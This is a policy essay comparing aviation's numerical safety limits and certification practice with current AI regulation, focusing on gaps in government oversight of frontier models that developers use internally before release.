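In aviation, manufacturers do much of the testing but do not choose how much risk is acceptable. Under a widely used standard, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. At that limit, a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have a particular failure of this kind about once every 33 years.

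*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has set a comparable failure rate for high-risk AI. Current AI standards are almost entirely about process. They may require a developer to assess a danger and document its decision, but they do not set a limit on the probability of disaster.

A public limit is not enough if the manufacturer certifies its own compliance. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat aviation partly as a warning about self-certification. American regulators had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Congress tightened the process in 2020.

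Governments cannot simply copy aviation's numerical safety standard. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft part will fail from tests and long accident records, but nobody has such a record for frontier models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that AI changes too fast for a pre-release audit to stay current, and that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than in aviation. It still presents aviation as a useful example, partly because the industry must report safety problems and shares what it learns.

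Governments could now adopt a division of labor in which a public body sets a minimum level of protection, companies propose ways to reach it, and independent testers check the evidence. The EU is closest to this, though the developer still proposes the limit. The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting a federal official set minimum requirements. Companies could still improve their tests, but they could no longer lower the standard on their own.

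### Models used only inside the company

Under most regimes, regulators know least about models that a developer uses but has not released. These models may also have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes internal systems that can read a company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Customers, journalists and rivals may notice when a product misbehaves, but outsiders usually depend on the company to tell them when an internal model does.

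Suppose a developer uses a new model for its own research for six months before releasing it. In California, New York and Illinois, it must send the state regular summaries of the risks. The summaries do not include the underlying test results, so officials cannot check whether the developer has described those results fairly. The developer's framework must also explain how it reviews safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the California and New York laws do not define that word.

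The EU's position is less clear. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that the AI Act covers most internal models in regular use, because a company that builds a model into a system for its own use has put that system into service. It also argues that the exemption for scientific research should not cover work to develop a commercial product. The Commission's own guidance suggests a narrower reading. Even if the broader reading is correct, the AI Office would mainly see the company's general framework, because a company has to give it a detailed Model Report only when the model goes on the market.

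Other governments see even less. China's rules for generative AI exempt models that a company does not offer to the public. American and British testers need A's consent to test its system. Japan requires no tests, and South Korea would depend on A to report that its system had crossed the compute threshold.

Internal models are also hard to assess because they can change continuously. Suppose company A treats a model as dangerous if it makes novices twice as successful at a laboratory task. In January, its internal model makes them 1.6 times as successful. A updates the model every week, and each update raises that figure by 2%, so after 13 weeks it is 1.6 × 1.02^13, or about 2.07. The model has crossed the threshold between two quarterly summaries, although no single update looked important. Under both the EU's Code and the state laws, the company decides which changes are large enough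 to require a new assessment.

Regulators get an earlier view of what companies do in older industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, and drug companies must send regulators their plans for human trials before starting them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine internal AI use in a similar way, by reading confidential records, interviewing staff, and conducting new reviews after major changes. They think auditors could soon do this well enough to rely less on a company's own statements. Audits that could rule out serious deception by the company are not yet feasible.

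Regulators would still have to decide when research becomes use. If every experiment required a report, researchers would waste time reporting harmless models and officials would struggle to find the dangerous ones. A workable rule could apply once a model can change important code, start large training runs or act outside a sealed test network. Developers could then report the model's abilities and permissions, and update the report whenever either changed substantially. New York's registration system will not provide this information, because it identifies developers but not the models they run.
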